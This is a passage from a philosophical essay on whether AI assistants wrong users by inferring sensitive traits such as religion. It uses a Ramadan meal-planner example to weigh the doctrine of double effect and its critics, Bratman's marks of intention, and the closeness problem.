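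Mainz replies that if consent is an act of communication, people can sometimes give it without meaning to, just as they can say other things they don't mean. He also thinks Rumbold and Wilson's view demands too much. Suppose the data scientist already knows how trucks correlate with votes and knows he can't stop himself from drawing the conclusion. On their view, he would have some obligation to put his fingers in his ears when his neighbour starts talking about the truck, although the neighbour wants him to hear about it. Rumbold and Wilson could answer that this is too much trouble to require of anyone, but Mainz thinks that answer fits badly with the importance they give to privacy.

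Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, takes a position between the two. People normally waive a right voluntarily, but they can also forfeit one through carelessness. On his account, this happens to a privacy right when a person should have seen a fairly substantial risk, failed to take reasonable precautions, and would unduly burden others by still expecting them to respect the right. A couple who quarrel loudly by an open window forfeit theirs, and Annabel usually would too. But if she had posted a note claiming privacy over any disorder that her DNA revealed, and respecting her wish placed almost no burden on others, Hanin thinks she might keep her right. He also accepts that people have rights over inferences from what they share, especially sensitive inferences they could not have predicted.

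This account gives no clear answer about the dinner request. A user who asks for meals after sunset during Ramadan can probably predict the inference about their religion, and could have asked for dinners at eight o'clock instead. But the developer could easily avoid recording the user's religion. Users have a stronger complaint when a model combines remarks whose significance they could not have guessed.

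In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz give another reason not to treat sharing as blanket permission. Someone who sends a friend a beach photograph may not realise that the friend can spot early skin cancer or a missing wedding ring in it. The sender can't know what the friend is able to infer, so it would be unfair to treat the photograph as permission for every inference. They conclude that sharing a fact does not waive any right against inferences from it, but they leave open whether such rights exist. In his earlier paper, Mainz had written that a person who waives the right over some information also waives it over anything inferred from that information. The Inference Principle can still hold after this change, but only if people never had a right against such inferences.

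Rumbold and Wilson conclude that Radar violated privacy, because most people regard suicidal thoughts as private. They accept a research project, which they advised, that looks for signs of flu in tweets, since flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their colds seem not to mind who knows. Hanin broadly shares their criticism of Radar but not their reasoning. The Inference Principle implies that detecting distress in legitimately obtained tweets violated nobody's privacy, though alerting followers could have been wrong for other reasons. The public anger does not show which view is right, because Radar both drew conclusions and passed them on, and the petitioners complained of both.

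Under Rumbold and Wilson's limit on the duty, people must protect only what they have reason to think others want kept private. This is a particular problem for religion, because ignorance of a minority's customs can excuse them. Rumbold and Wilson discuss an Orthodox Jewish woman who regards a photograph of her uncovered hair as private, and an English villager who shares it without knowing that she would object. They say people should consider whether someone may belong to a minority, but Hanin replies that even careful people will sometimes guess wrong. He thinks the villager could violate the woman's right without being to blame, and still owe her some remedy. A developer who has tested a meal planner on requests made during Ramadan has less excuse than the villager.

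### Probable conclusions and wrongful beliefs

An assistant usually reaches only a probable conclusion about someone's religion. In *Don't Look* (2021), a dissertation on the ethics of privacy, Munch considers whether this matters. A statistical inference concludes that what is true of most members of a group is probably true of a particular member: most people who ask for dinners after sunset during Ramadan are Muslim, and this user asked for them, so this user is probably Muslim. Such evidence may justify only a degree of confidence, whereas looking into a safe with an X-ray machine can justify outright belief about its contents.

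Munch argues that statistical inferences can be as objectionable as ordinary snooping. He finds that the leading explanations of why privacy violations are wrong also apply to evidence that makes something merely probable. One is that snooping exposes people to later harm, and an employer who is 90% sure that an applicant is ill can reject her as easily as one who is certain. Mainz replies that the X-ray case differs in how the information was obtained, because someone with an X-ray machine looks without permission, while the statistician reasons from facts obtained legitimately. That reply depends on the Inference Principle. Munch's argument is also limited, since he does not identify which statistical inferences violate privacy.

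A more radical view is that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, whatever anyone does with it. Philosophers call this doxastic wronging. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, traces it to the role beliefs play in our relationships. She distinguishes it from moral encroachment, the claim that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. So a conclusion about someone's religion could be well supported by the evidence and still wrong them.

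The main objection is that people can't choose their beliefs, and nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. Munch, who argues that privacy rights may bear on what we should believe, concedes that his argument requires some direct control over belief, which is controversial. The objection is weaker for software because a developer can decide whether to build a feature that infers religion. But then the wrong, if there is one, lies in that decision rather than in the inference. Basu's reason is also easier to apply to a friend than to a meal planner. The experiments with probes leave it unclear whether a model holds anything like a belief about its user.

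### The subject's intention and the agent's

Rumbold and Wilson's argument depends on what the subject intended to reveal, while double effect concerns what the agent intended to find out. The argument's heavy reliance on intention is therefore not in itself support for a rule against intended inferences.

Samaritans intended Radar to detect distress as a means of getting help to people. A different app might sort tweets by mood to recommend articles, and its makers might foresee that it would single out the same distressed people, without needing it to. The people tweeting would have intended to reveal the same amount in both cases, so on Rumbold and Wilson's view the tweeters' right would cover both inferences. Double effect would be stricter with Samaritans because it intended the inference, even though its purpose was kinder.

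Rumbold and Wilson ask whether the agent had reason to think the subject wanted privacy, and whether the agent could have avoided the inference. A developer who only foresees an inference can meet both conditions. Their argument might therefore show that some inferences wrong people, but it gives no reason to think that intended inferences are worse than foreseen ones.

Munch's later work comes closer to supplying such a reason. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy …*, a paper on the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, he proposes that every violation of the right to privacy is a form of inquiry. To inquire, a person must want the answer to a question and take steps towards finding it. Someone who looks up at the sky only to stretch a stiff neck is not inquiring into the weather. On this account, a developer who logs users' religion is inquiring into their faith, but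 one whose planner merely suggests late dinners is not.

Munch considers a counterexample from the philosopher Andrei Marmor. Bob is playing with a new X-ray machine and points it at what he takes to be a bare wall in Mary's house. He isn't trying to find anything out, yet he seems to violate her privacy. Munch responds by widening the account to include steps that could form part of an inquiry, even if the person taking them has no such aim. He compares this to criminal law, which distinguishes intentional from negligent or reckless versions of the same wrong. On the amended account, someone can violate another person's privacy without intending to, though intention may affect how serious the violation is.

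### Three possible wrongs

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows in line with the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the type of information, the roles of the subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which the sender passes it on. Friends may tell each other secrets, for instance, on the understanding that neither will publish them. The theory explains why a user might tell a caterer when to deliver but object if the caterer learned their religion. It is harder to apply when an assistant draws a conclusion and tells nobody, because it is unclear whether any information has flowed, and people may not yet have settled norms about what an assistant may conclude.

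An inference could therefore involve at least three wrongs. The first is the inference itself, as in the case of Holmes or in Basu's view of belief. The second is a loss of control over how we present ourselves. Marmor, whose account Rumbold and Wilson adopt, holds that the right to privacy protects a reasonable measure of this control, including the ability to show different sides of ourselves to different people. The third is later harm, such as discrimination by an employer. Marmor treats this as a separate concern from privacy, but Munch argues that the risk of uncovering information that others could abuse is part of what makes some privacy violations wrong, even if no abuse follows.

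| Version | The inference itself | Loss of control over self-presentation | Later harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | Possible, if the model draws it | Little or none | Unlikely |
| Pork-free menu | Possible | Slight | Unlikely, beyond an unsuitable menu |
| Religion log | Possible | Clear | A real risk |
| Caterer's note | Possible, but the caterer draws it | Clear, if the user wanted privacy | Depends on the caterer |

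The inference itself is probably not a serious wrong. The assistant draws the same conclusion for the pork-free menu as for the religion log, and it is hard to believe that the two are about equally bad. This suggests that people object to the log mostly because it gives the developer a lasting description that the user never offered, which an advertiser or a hacker could later obtain. In the menu case, the assistant treats the user as a Muslim without having been told, which some users would dislike, but no such description remains.

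The caterer may not be able to avoid noticing what late deliveries during Ramadan suggest about the user, so even Rumbold and Wilson would probably excuse the inference. But the user has lost the chance to decide whether the caterer should know. If the assistant could have worded the note differently, the user's complaint is against whoever designed or instructed the assistant.

How double effect applies to the log depends on which wrong counts as the bad effect. If it is the loss of control, the developer seems to intend it, or something very close to it, because the log's purpose is to hold a description that users did not choose to give. If it is later discrimination, a developer who records religion only to suggest better recipes does not intend it but can foresee that the log creates a risk of it.

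## How to tell an intended inference from a foreseen one

The doctrine of double effect distinguishes between intending the user's loss of control and intending only something very close to it. Anyone who bases a rule on the doctrine therefore needs a way to tell which of the two the developer of the religion log intends.

Thomas Aquinas usually gets credit for the doctrine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to his discussion of self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill an attacker to save their own life. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, here saving the defender and killing the attacker. He considered the act lawful if the defender intends only the first effect and uses no more force than necessary.

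In 1949 Joseph Mangan gave the doctrine of double effect its best-known modern form. A person may do something they expect to have both a good and a bad effect if the act meets four conditions.

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

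Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must also try to minimise it, even if they have to accept extra risk or give up some of the benefit.

Suppose the user is harmed if the caterer learns their religion. The assistant's note meets the first three conditions, since writing to a caterer is innocent, nobody wants the caterer to know, and the delivery doesn't depend on the caterer knowing. Whether dinner is a good enough reason for that harm is debatable. Walzer's duty is clearer here, because it requires the assistant not to mention sunset if "half past seven" would do.

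In traditional Catholic teaching, the ban on intended harm is absolute. Secular versions can be milder, requiring only a stronger justification for an intended harm than for the same harm as a side effect. The milder version suits inferences better, because guessing a dinner guest's religion is much less serious than killing.

### The two bombers

The standard illustration involves two bomber pilots. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a version by the philosopher Michael Bratman. The terror bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrify the enemy's population and weaken its war effort. The tactical bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows the blast will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a lot but has decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths.

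Both pilots know that the children will die, and both missions help the war effort equally. The difference is that the terror bomber needs the deaths for his plan to work and the tactical bomber doesn't. Many people think this difference makes the terror bomber's mission impermissible, while the tactical bomber's may be permissible. Whether they are right is a separate question from how to draw the distinction.

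The developer of the religion log is like the terror bomber in one respect, because the log would fail if the assistant never worked out anyone's religion. The developer of an ordinary meal planner is more like the tactical bomber.

### Why "merely foreseen" is not an excuse

Under the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm that nobody intended can still be wrong, though people often read the doctrine as permitting any such harm. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) compares real merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with imaginary gravediggers who hand out the same oil to get more business. Only the gravediggers intend anyone to die, but Foot regards both groups as murderers. Supporters of the doctrine can agree with her, because making a living is not a good enough reason to poison people, even as a side effect.

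The tactical bomber may also have done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the laws of war also require armies to take precautions, to give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit, and to move them away from military targets where feasible. The philosophers' example leaves out these duties.

People also use the word "merely" to avoid facing a decision. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, describes a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview but treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts, not something he has decided. Rozeboom thinks this is a failure of rationality, because a fully rational decision includes the drawbacks the person weighed, even though he need not intend them. Similarly, a developer who launches an assistant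 after tests show that its notes reveal users' religions has decided to accept that exposure.

Intending a harm as a means is not always wrong. A surgeon may amputate a limb to save a life, and a dentist may prod a sore tooth to find out where it hurts. So even if the pork-free menu involves an intended inference, and that inference is a small harm, it doesn't follow that the assistant should have included pork.

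### Bratman's three marks of intention

To apply the doctrine, we need to know what somebody intends, but people's own accounts may be self-serving. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) takes a more useful approach and looks at the role an intention plays in a person's planning. He imagines running a marathon knowing that it will wear down his sneakers. He intends to reach the track by nine o'clock, as a means to running the race, but he only expects to wear down the shoes. The intention differs from the expectation in three ways.

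First, people reason about how to achieve what they intend. Because Bratman intends to be at the track by nine, he has to work out how to get there, but he gives no thought to how to wear down his shoes. Second, intentions rule out conflicting options. Someone can want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, but can't rationally intend both. Third, people adjust their efforts to achieve what they intend. Bratman uses what he sees to stay on course on the way to the track, but he doesn't check during the race that his soles are wearing away.

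These marks don't depend on anyone's private feelings, which makes them attractive for software. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned Bratman's account into a formal logic in which an agent can foresee the side effects of its actions without intending them all. Whether a language model has intentions, and whose intentions count if it doesn't, are further questions. For now, the table treats the assistant and the people behind it as jointly having a plan.

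| Version | Do they work out how to get the inference? | Do they rule out options that would prevent it? | Do they try again if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | No | No | No |
| Pork-free menu | Yes, to choose the dishes | Yes, if the choice depends on it | Yes, by looking for another clue or asking |
| Religion log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caterer's note | No | No | No |

The religion log has all three marks. The developer has to decide which clues the assistant should use, would reject a privacy setting that hid them, and might have the assistant ask a leading question when a profile is still blank. The plain plan has none of them. If the user had asked for dinners at eight o'clock without mentioning the month, the assistant would have written much the same menu, and nobody would have felt anything was missing.

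The caterer's note also has none of the marks of an intended inference. If the caterer doesn't notice what month it is and so misses the inference, the assistant doesn't send a second note with a hint. Foot makes a similar point about the driver of a runaway tram who steers away from five men on the track and towards one. If the one man survives by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver doesn't get off and kill him with a crowbar, because the driver wasn't trying to kill him.

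The pork-free menu is the important case because its purpose is harmless. The assistant works out the user's religion in order to decide which dishes to leave out. It would not discard the word "Ramadan" before choosing the dishes, because it needs that clue to choose them. If the clue were missing, it would look for another one earlier in the conversation or ask about the user's diet. An assistant that behaves like this intends the inference, just as Bratman intends to be at the track by nine.

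An assistant may reach a conclusion while reading a request, without having set out to learn anything, and only then find it useful. Similarly, someone who finds a coin in the street and buys a coffee with it intended to spend the coin but not to find it. On the definition used here, the inference still counts as intended once the assistant relies on the conclusion to choose the dishes, because the conclusion is then a means in its plan. But a rule that covered only the forming of inferences would have to treat an assistant that sought the conclusion differently from one that reached it without trying.

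Tracking an inference, the third mark, doesn't prove that someone intends it. Bratman notes that a runner might keep an eye on his soles to estimate how far he has run, without intending to wear them down. Similarly, a privacy team might count how often the meal planner gives away users' religions in order to reduce the number. A rule that treated all tracking as proof of intention would discourage the testing that Walzer's duty seems to require.

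### The closeness problem

The marks work well when the harm and the means are clearly different things. Often they aren't, and philosophers call the resulting difficulty the problem of closeness. Foot illustrates it with cave explorers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the exit. Floodwater is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. Foot thinks it would be ridiculous for them to use it and then claim that they intended only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. But she admits that supporters of the doctrine will have trouble explaining where to draw the line.

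Jonathan Bennett applied the same reasoning to the terror bomber. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) explain Bennett's point that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, the plan would have worked just as well. On a strict view of intention, then, even the terror bomber doesn't intend to kill anyone.

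Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that something has to make the civilians look dead. The bomber could have tried holograms but chose to kill them, so the killing is a means after all. This seems right, but Delaney then describes a harder case from Mark Johnston. The enemy is hidden in a fortress and can see only screens that show whether a nuclear weapon has gone off over a civilian target. The attackers detonate one and the enemy surrenders, but the deaths play no part in causing the surrender, because the attackers needed only the detonation.

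Developers could use the same defences. One might insist that its app recorded only who was fasting for Ramadan, never anyone's religion, which resembles the explorers' excuse. An advertiser selling Eid gifts could borrow Bennett's argument and say that it doesn't need the people on its list to be Muslim, only to shop as though they were. Delaney's reply works against this advertiser if it found its customers by working out who was Muslim, but not if a program simply sorted users by what they were likely to buy and one unlabelled group turned out to be almost entirely Muslim. Then, as with Johnston's screens, no step in the plan uses the fact in question, which here is the users' religion.

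### The fast and the faster

The closeness problem arises even in the original dinner request. Is recognising a religious fast a separate step from recognising the faster's religion? It helps to list what an assistant might conclude from a request for dinners after sunset during Ramadan:

- somebody will be fasting for Ramadan;
- that person is Muslim;
- that person is the user.

The first conclusion is open to doubt because the user may be a nurse on late shifts, and so is the last, because the dinners may be for the in-laws. The step from the first to the second is much less doubtful. Some people who aren't Muslim fast for a day or two to keep a friend company, but recognising that someone is keeping the fast as a religious duty more or less means recognising their religion. An assistant can therefore recognise the fast without concluding anything about the user, but once it recognises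 that the user is observing the fast, it can't easily claim to have no view of the user's religion.

This makes the pork-free menu harder to classify. One assistant might reason that the user is Muslim and so won't want pork. Another might reason that people don't generally serve pork at Ramadan dinners, which is a fact about the meal, whoever is eating it. The two menus could be identical, but only the first assistant relied on a conclusion about the user, so on a strict view only the first intended an inference. The second assistant's reasoning seems innocent, since anyone planning a menu needs to know the occasion but not the guest's beliefs. But a developer could also cite that reasoning afterwards to excuse an assistant that had relied on the user's religion.

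### Attempts to draw the line

*The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (FitzPatrick, 2006) bases a test on the difference between causing a harm and constituting it. Bombing a munitions plant causes the deaths of people next door, but blowing a man to pieces also constitutes his death, near enough, because his being dead consists in his being in pieces. An agent can't dismiss a harm as a side effect if the means constitutes it, but may be able to if the means only causes it.

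When applied to inferences, this test works best against the most obvious excuses. Observing Ramadan as a religious duty is part of being an observant Muslim, so a profile that lists the user as "observes Ramadan" has recorded their religion under another name. The entry "prefers dinner after half past seven" records only evidence of their religion, since eating late is neither part of being Muslim nor a cause of it. Most of the clues that language models use are of this second kind. The test was designed for cases of physical harm, and it offers little guidance on how strong the evidence must be before recording the clue amounts to recording the attribute.

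Bratman's work also raises a doubt about the test. A skilled basketball player intends to take a jump shot and knows that it involves stopping on his left foot. Bratman thinks the player need not intend to stop on that foot, although doing so is part of the shot. If Bratman is right, someone who intends an action doesn't automatically intend everything it consists of. FitzPatrick can answer that he doesn't need intentions to extend that far. He needs only that the harm is too close for the agent to claim the leniency the doctrine allows for side effects.

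Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and whether this involvement harmed them. If both are true, he calls it direct agency. He thinks this is harder to justify than indirect agency, in which the agent intends no such involvement or the involvement does no harm. The terror bomber is a direct agent because he involves the civilians in an explosion for his own ends, whether he needs them to be dead or only to seem dead. Quinn objects to the presumption that other people are available for one's purposes.

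Quinn's proposal fits the religion log well. The developer uses people's conversations to build a list, and it doesn't matter whether the buyer cares about the users' faith or only about their shopping. The proposal also explains why the pork-free menu seems so different. There the assistant uses a conclusion about the user, but for the user's own purpose and with no obvious harm. Of the three proposals, Quinn's comes closest to what people seem to dislike about profiling.

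However, Fischer and colleagues argue that the closeness problem returns. In their example, Jack wants Sam out of the library so that he can ask Mary on a date, and sends him to a coffeehouse with a made-up story about music. On the way, a drunk driver kills Sam. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something to further his purpose, and Sam died as a result, so Quinn's definition makes Jack a direct agent of Sam's death, which seems absurd. Quinn could avoid this by requiring the harm to come from the very aspect of the plan that served the purpose, because Sam's absence served Jack's purpose and the drive was incidental. But then the terror bomber could argue that the civilians' seeming dead served his purpose and their actual deaths were incidental.

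The caterer's note has the same structure. The assistant includes the user's mealtimes to get dinner delivered, and the caterer works out the user's religion from them. On the broad reading of Quinn, this is direct agency if the exposure is a harm. (Fischer and colleagues add that Quinn means harms that violate the victim's rights, and philosophers disagree about whether inferences do that.) On the narrow reading, the agency is indirect, because the hour served to get dinner delivered and the mention of sunset was incidental. The answer depends on how finely we describe the note, which is the difficulty Quinn hoped to avoid. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, accepts that the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if intentions are construed so narrowly, but he too finds fault with Quinn's solution.

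In *What have I done?*, Chappell (2013) thinks the search for a measure of closeness was a mistake. What people intend depends on our shared understanding of what counts as doing a given thing, not on how they describe the act to themselves. Someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head intends to kill, whatever they tell themselves.

How likely a result is also doesn't determine whether it is intended. In Chappell's example, she goes for a bike ride, certain that it will slightly change the region's health statistics, but she doesn't intend to change them. She does intend to beat her personal best, though on a windy day she probably won't. So an inference can be highly predictable without being intended. *What have I done?* also points out that people usually have several intentions at once. A developer who logs religion in order to suggest better recipes therefore can't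 conclude that logging religion was unintended just because the aim was better recipes.

Chappell's approach gives sensible answers in clear cases. Nearly anyone would say that filling in a field marked "observes Ramadan" records someone's religion, but few would say that of suggesting seven late dinners. The pork-free menu is less clear. If a waiter notices a customer's headscarf and recommends the chicken, some people would say he had worked out her religion and others that he was just being considerate. Chappell accepts that shared understandings vary between societies and leave some cases open. There may not yet be much shared understanding about assistants that draw thousands of conclusions a minute.

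According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution to the closeness problem has emerged. The lack of one matters less for a model specification than for a moral theory. Delaney considers a rule that would count the terror bomber as intending the deaths whenever he knows that making people look dead will kill them. He rejects it because it distorts the concept of intention to save the doctrine. But the drafter of a specification isn't analysing a concept and can stipulate that recording a Ramadan fast counts as recording religion. They would still need a reason for choosing that particular clue, and the reason would probably concern how much the clue reveals, not what anyone intended.

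### What people call intentional

Even a perfect definition would need people or models to apply it, and people's judgments of intention can depend on whether the effect is good or bad. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In the first, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In the second version, the programme helps the environment, and only 23% of readers said he had helped it intentionally.

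The chairman's plan and attitude were the same in both stories. In a second experiment, Knobe told people about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the move put them in the line of fire, 77% said he had done that intentionally, compared with 30% when it took them out of the line of fire. By Bratman's marks, all four side effects were unintended. The chairman, for example, wouldn't have tried again if the environment had come through unharmed.

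The doctrine is supposed to help us decide what is permissible, but it can't do so if people first decide that an act is wrong and then describe its bad effect as intended. Delaney quotes a condition from Alison McIntyre that is meant to prevent this: whatever separates the intended from the foreseen must not depend on judgments about what is permissible. Chappell's view seems especially vulnerable to this problem, because it relies on ordinary descriptions of actions and treats what people intend and what they do intentionally as nearly the same once the act is complete.

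A specification that asked graders to judge intent could have the same problem. Suppose two meal planners reveal users' religions as a by-product, one to an insurer and the other to a charity that delivers food parcels. If Knobe's effect carries over, graders would more often decide that the first planner had revealed them on purpose. They might be right to mark it down, since an insurer can do more damage, but they would be recording that harm as intent. A language model used as a grader may have learned the same tendency from human writing, though Knobe's experiments can't show that.

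Bratman's 1984 paper suggests a partial defence. He accepts that we might say a runner wore down his sneakers intentionally, at least if they were a family heirloom and he noticed the damage as he ran. But he argues that we say this because we want to hold people responsible for what they knowingly do, and that it tells us little about what they intended. Knobe asked about what the chairman and the lieutenant did intentionally. Graders might do better if they were asked to check for the three marks instead of being asked about intention.

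One simple check is to remove the mention of Ramadan from the request and see whether the assistant asks a leading question or searches old conversations for a substitute. This would catch an assistant that goes looking for the user's religion, but not one that silently relies on it when the clue is already there. It would also reveal little about the developer's plan. The best evidence of that is probably in the company's own documents. A target for the share of profiles with a religion filled in, for example, would be strong evidence that the developer intended the inference.

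## Whether intention affects what is permissible

Even if a company's documents prove that it intended its assistant to infer users' religion, the doctrine of double effect still depends on the claim that the company's intention affects whether it may do so. Most moral philosophers used to accept this claim. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, still does, but he thinks it has probably become a minority view. The doctrine may be more popular outside philosophy. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* cites experiments in which many people found it intuitive. Some philosophers have also come to accept it. Foot denied in 1967 that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm mattered, but Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, notes that she had changed her mind by 1985.

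### Three arguments against double effect

Thomson imagines a dying patient in severe pain who wants a drug that will relieve the pain and also kill him. Under the doctrine of double effect, a doctor may inject the drug to relieve pain but not to cause death. In a 1999 passage that Cavanaugh quotes, Thomson asks what happens if the only available doctor would inject in order to kill, or can't tell what she intends. Under the doctrine, this doctor may not inject, so the patient goes on suffering, which Thomson finds absurd. The example is somewhat artificial because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specialists agree that opioids rarely suppress breathing when doctors use them appropriately.

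1. Whether the doctor may inject depends only on what she should consider when deciding whether to inject.
2. She should consider the patient's pain, his wishes and what the drug will do to him, but not her own intention.
3. Therefore, her intention does not affect whether she may inject.

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, gives another example. Alfred wants his sick wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that Alfred may give it to her. His intention puts him gravely at fault, but it doesn't make giving her the medicine wrong.

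McMahan rejects the first premise. He thinks an intention can make an act wrong even though conscientious people don't decide what to do by inspecting their intentions. They usually form an intention only after deciding that the act is permissible. A terror bomber, however, already has a plan, and he may want to know whether it is permissible to drop his bombs for the reason he has in mind. McMahan thinks it can be impermissible.

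In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) replies that objections like Thomson's rest on a misunderstanding of how intention figures in the doctrine. His version relies on the difference between a type of act and a particular instance of it. One way to use that difference is to ask whether a doctor could give this drug to this patient as part of some acceptable plan, whatever this doctor has in mind. The patient would then get the injection, but the doctrine could no longer be used to condemn one of two identical acts because of the agent's private purpose.

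In *Intention and Permissibility*, a pair of papers by T. M. Scanlon and Jonathan Dancy, Scanlon compares two hospital cases. In one, a doctor withholds scarce medicine from a patient because five others need it. In the other, the doctor withholds it so that the patient will die and his organs will save five people. The doctor does the same thing to the patient in both cases, but only the second seems wrong. Scanlon explains the difference by the limits of the duty to treat the patient, rather than by the doctor's intention, which is the obvious explanation. He argues that other patients' need for the medicine justifies an exception to that duty, but their need for his organs does not.

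1. An act is impermissible when there are decisive reasons against it.
2. An agent's intention shows what the agent took to be a reason for acting.
3. Acting on a bad reason is a fault in the agent's deliberation, and it does not add a reason against the act.
4. Therefore, a bad intention does not by itself make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

Defenders of double effect reject the third premise because they think morality can forbid acting for certain reasons. In later work, Scanlon objects that we can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason. McMahan replies with the example of a man who could save a stranger with little effort or risk, but doesn't see her need as a reason to save her and has no other reason. If he can't choose to see her need as a reason, he can't choose to save her, and it would follow that he does nothing wrong by letting her die. Scanlon claims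 only to have explained certain cases and leaves open whether intention matters in others.

We can use his approach to condemn the religion log without mentioning intention. If advertising revenue is not a good enough reason to record people's religion, then recording it for that revenue is wrong regardless of the developer's state of mind.

Alison McIntyre makes a different objection in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect, as she had in a 2001 paper.

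1. Each standard example of double effect has its own justification, such as the patient's consent or the need to reduce a greater risk.
2. Once we spell out these justifications, they fully explain why the harm is permissible.
3. The justifications do not come from double effect.
4. Therefore, double effect is not a single principle, and its examples may have in common only that each is an exception to the general ban on causing death.

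One of McIntyre's examples is risky surgery. The surgeon intends to expose the patient to a risk of death, because that is how the operation lowers the greater risk the patient already faced. Double effect therefore can't justify the surgery by calling the risk a side effect. McIntyre suggests that the doctrine looks like one principle because of its history. Catholic moralists who began with an absolute ban on causing death could narrow it to a ban on intentional killing, which allowed many unrelated exceptions at once.

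Defenders reject the second premise. They point out that many people see a moral difference between the tactical bomber and the terror bomber even when both kill the same children for the same victory. McIntyre's argument seems stronger for inferences than for bombing. The pork-free menu is justified because it serves the user, and the caterer's note is justified because the caterer needs a delivery time. Someone drafting a specification could write rules about those reasons directly.

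### Replies in defence of intention

Thomas Nagel's reply, in his 1979 lecture *The Limits of Objectivity*, begins with a car crash. You need a car to get your injured friends to hospital, and the only one nearby belongs to a frightened woman who has locked herself in her bathroom, leaving you with her grandchild. If you twisted the child's arm outside the door, she might tell you where the keys are. Twisting the child's arm would be a much smaller evil than failing to get your friends to hospital, but most people would hesitate to do it.

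Nagel explains the hesitation by what it means to aim at something. As in Bratman's account, people adjust their actions to bring about what they aim at but not what they merely foresee, so if twisting the child's arm didn't hurt, "you would twist harder, or try the other arm". The child's pain, which should be a reason to stop, has become your reason to go on. Similarly, a developer who wants to log users' religion treats a user's reluctance to discuss it as an obstacle to get round, when it should count against asking.

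Nagel recognises the objection that someone who uses an evil as a means is ultimately pursuing a greater good, so it is unclear why the immediate aim should matter so much. He thinks it matters from the agent's own point of view but not from a detached one, and that this conflict has "no natural resolution". His account is better at explaining why intended harm feels worse than at showing that it is worse. It also applies only if the intended result is an evil. The assistant that prepares a pork-free menu may persist in working out the user's diet too, but it isn't obviously aiming at anything bad.

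Quinn replies by objecting to treating other people as available for one's purposes. In *Failures of Just War Theory*, Kamm (2004) summarises his view as being that people who merely foresee a harm may give too little weight to the victims' interests, but that treating the victims as available is a further wrong, even if the harm is the same. Thomson doubts that using people is especially disrespectful. She imagines someone escaping a gunman by rushing across a narrow bridge and knocking another person off it. The runner doesn't use the other person but acts as if they weren't there, which Thomson thinks shows just as little respect.

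*A problem for the doctrine of double effect* (Reibetanz 1998) raises another difficulty. If Quinn is right that certain reasons make an act wrong, then any act done for those reasons should be wrong. But people can act for those reasons in ways that seem permissible, including some that double effect is supposed to allow.

McMahan also considers Quinn's view that people have stronger rights against intended harm than against foreseen harm. Kamm objects that if a raid would be permissible for a tactical bomber, a terror bomber's victims can't say how his intention affects them. McMahan replies that the same reasoning would undermine a distinction Kamm accepts, between killing and letting die. Suppose a murderer is about to kill someone, and you may let it happen because a rescue would break several of your bones. It still seems wrong to shoot the victim yourself to keep his organs usable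 for transplants, even though he would have died at the same time anyway. If killing can matter without making the victim worse off, perhaps intention can too. This weakens Kamm's objection, but it doesn't show that people have stronger rights against intended harm.

Two other defenders try to explain why intended harm is worse. Ralph Wedgwood holds that the reason against an act is normally stronger if the agent intends its bad effect, because people are more fully involved as agents in what they intend. Victor Tadros objects to forcing people to serve goals they have no duty to serve. His idea fits the religion log fairly well, because users who came for recipes end up helping to build an advertiser's list. But a developer who kept the conversations for another purpose and later sold the same information would also make users serve its goals.

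### Effects that people rely on but do not aim at

A developer might benefit from an inference without seeking it. Frances Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect may cover this case. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, illustrates the doctrine with Kamm's example of a party. The hosts want to have fun but wouldn't hold the party if they had to clean up alone. They hold it because they expect their guests to feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Pruss (2020), in *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect*, describes the three effects as an intended good, a foreseen evil, and a further good that the evil causes. The further good is one of the agent's reasons for acting, but the agent doesn't intend it.

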